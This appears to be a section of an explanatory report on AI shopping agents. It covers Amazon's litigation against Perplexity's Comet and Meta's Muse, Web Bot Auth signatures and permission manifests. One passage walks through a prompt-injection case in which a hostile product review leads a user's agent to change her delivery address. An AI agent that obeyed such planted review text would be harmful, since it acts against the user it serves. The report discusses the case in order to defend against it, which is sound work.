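A store can refuse an agent even when the agent's developer and user allow it to shop anywhere. Amazon has tried to exclude other companies' agents through the courts, its terms of service and technical blocks.

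In March 2026, Amazon won a court order that stopped the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from working inside Amazon accounts. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and on a similar California law. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order and returned the case to the lower court.

The decision depends on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one accessing Amazon.

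They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an agent (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in these laws and the facts about Comet, so it doesn't establish a general right to send agents into shops. The judges said they weren't creating a new set of rules for AI agents. An agent whose browser runs on its developer's servers might fare worse, because the developer's computers would then be contacting the shop. A footnote also leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

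Amazon has taken up that option. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's case now relies on contract law. The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had agreed to. Meta had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

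Some of Amazon's objections concern security. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. Other objections are commercial, such as the complaint that agents bypass Amazon's personalised recommendations, though a shopper might prefer to skip these.

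Amazon also has its own agent, "Buy For Me," which buys products from other merchants' websites using the customer's Amazon address and card. Forrester notes that it drew a backlash from merchants during testing. In March 2026, Amazon gave merchants a way to submit their product data themselves. Amazon can then send the customer to the merchant's site or have the agent complete the purchase.

An agent can become much less useful if one large shop refuses it. In the 2025 Comet data, Amazon accounted for 3.5% of all agent requests, and shopping for goods accounted for 8.9%. If all the Amazon requests were for goods, losing Amazon would affect about 39% of those shopping requests (3.5 ÷ 8.9). Some of those users would buy elsewhere, but others want Amazon because their account, order history or delivery subscription is there.

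Users may also face some of the legal risk. In comments on McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against shoppers. He also warns that people could get into legal trouble by accident if they had to check every site's rules before visiting it. An agent that opens hundreds of sites would increase that risk.

### What an agent's signature proves

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, offers a technical answer to Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key and signs the agent's web requests with the matching private key. A shop can then verify that a request came from that company's agent and not from a bot using its name. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signatures to let merchants tell approved agents from other automated visitors.

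When agents identify themselves, a shop has more choices than admitting or blocking all bots. It could let known agents browse, limit how fast they send requests, and contact the developer when something goes wrong. But identification makes an agent easier to exclude. A developer that expects Amazon to block its agent has little reason to identify it, unless shops offer identified agents better access.

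A signature of this kind proves who runs an agent but doesn't show whether someone has hijacked it. Suppose a prompt injection in Eve's review gets Alice's agent to change the delivery address on her account. The request's signature is valid because it comes from the right company's agent, working in Alice's real session. Checking the agent's software for tampering wouldn't help either, since the injection changes only the text the agent reads.

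The shop would need evidence about the action itself to catch the attack. It could require Alice to approve a new address herself, much as the services in Hossen's tests accepted only the access the user had named. A Cart Mandate records this kind of approval for a purchase, but it helps only if she reads it. A shop that receives both signatures would know which company's agent placed the order and that Alice approved it, but not why the agent picked that product.

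Identification is more useful for limiting the damage once an attack is under way. If a shop sees a thousand address changes in an hour from one developer's agents, it can block those agents and warn the developer. However, this would also block every legitimate shopper who uses them.

A permission manifest is a file that a website publishes to tell identified agents what they may do, similar to the robots.txt file that lists the pages search engines should not crawl. A shop might allow agents to search and fill a cart, but forbid them to post reviews or change account settings. That would leave agents far more useful than Amazon's ban on Muse does.

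A manifest protects against hijacking only if ordinary code, rather than the agent's model, enforces it, as in CELLMATE. The code would need a way to match a general rule such as "no reviews" to specific buttons or requests on the site.

Shops would also write manifests in their own interest. A retailer could forbid agents from comparing its prices with a rival's, and a fraudulent shop could permit everything. Alice would still need her own limits on spending and data, and her agent should apply the stricter rule when her limits conflict with a shop's manifest.

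No public tests show how signed identity or permission manifests affect the attack success rate or the share of purchases that agents complete. A fair comparison would give the same agent the same shopping list under three conditions: enrolled shops only, all shops with a spending limit, and all shops with signed mandates. It would have to include dishonest sellers and products that only unenrolled shops stock, and count bad purchases as well as failed ones.
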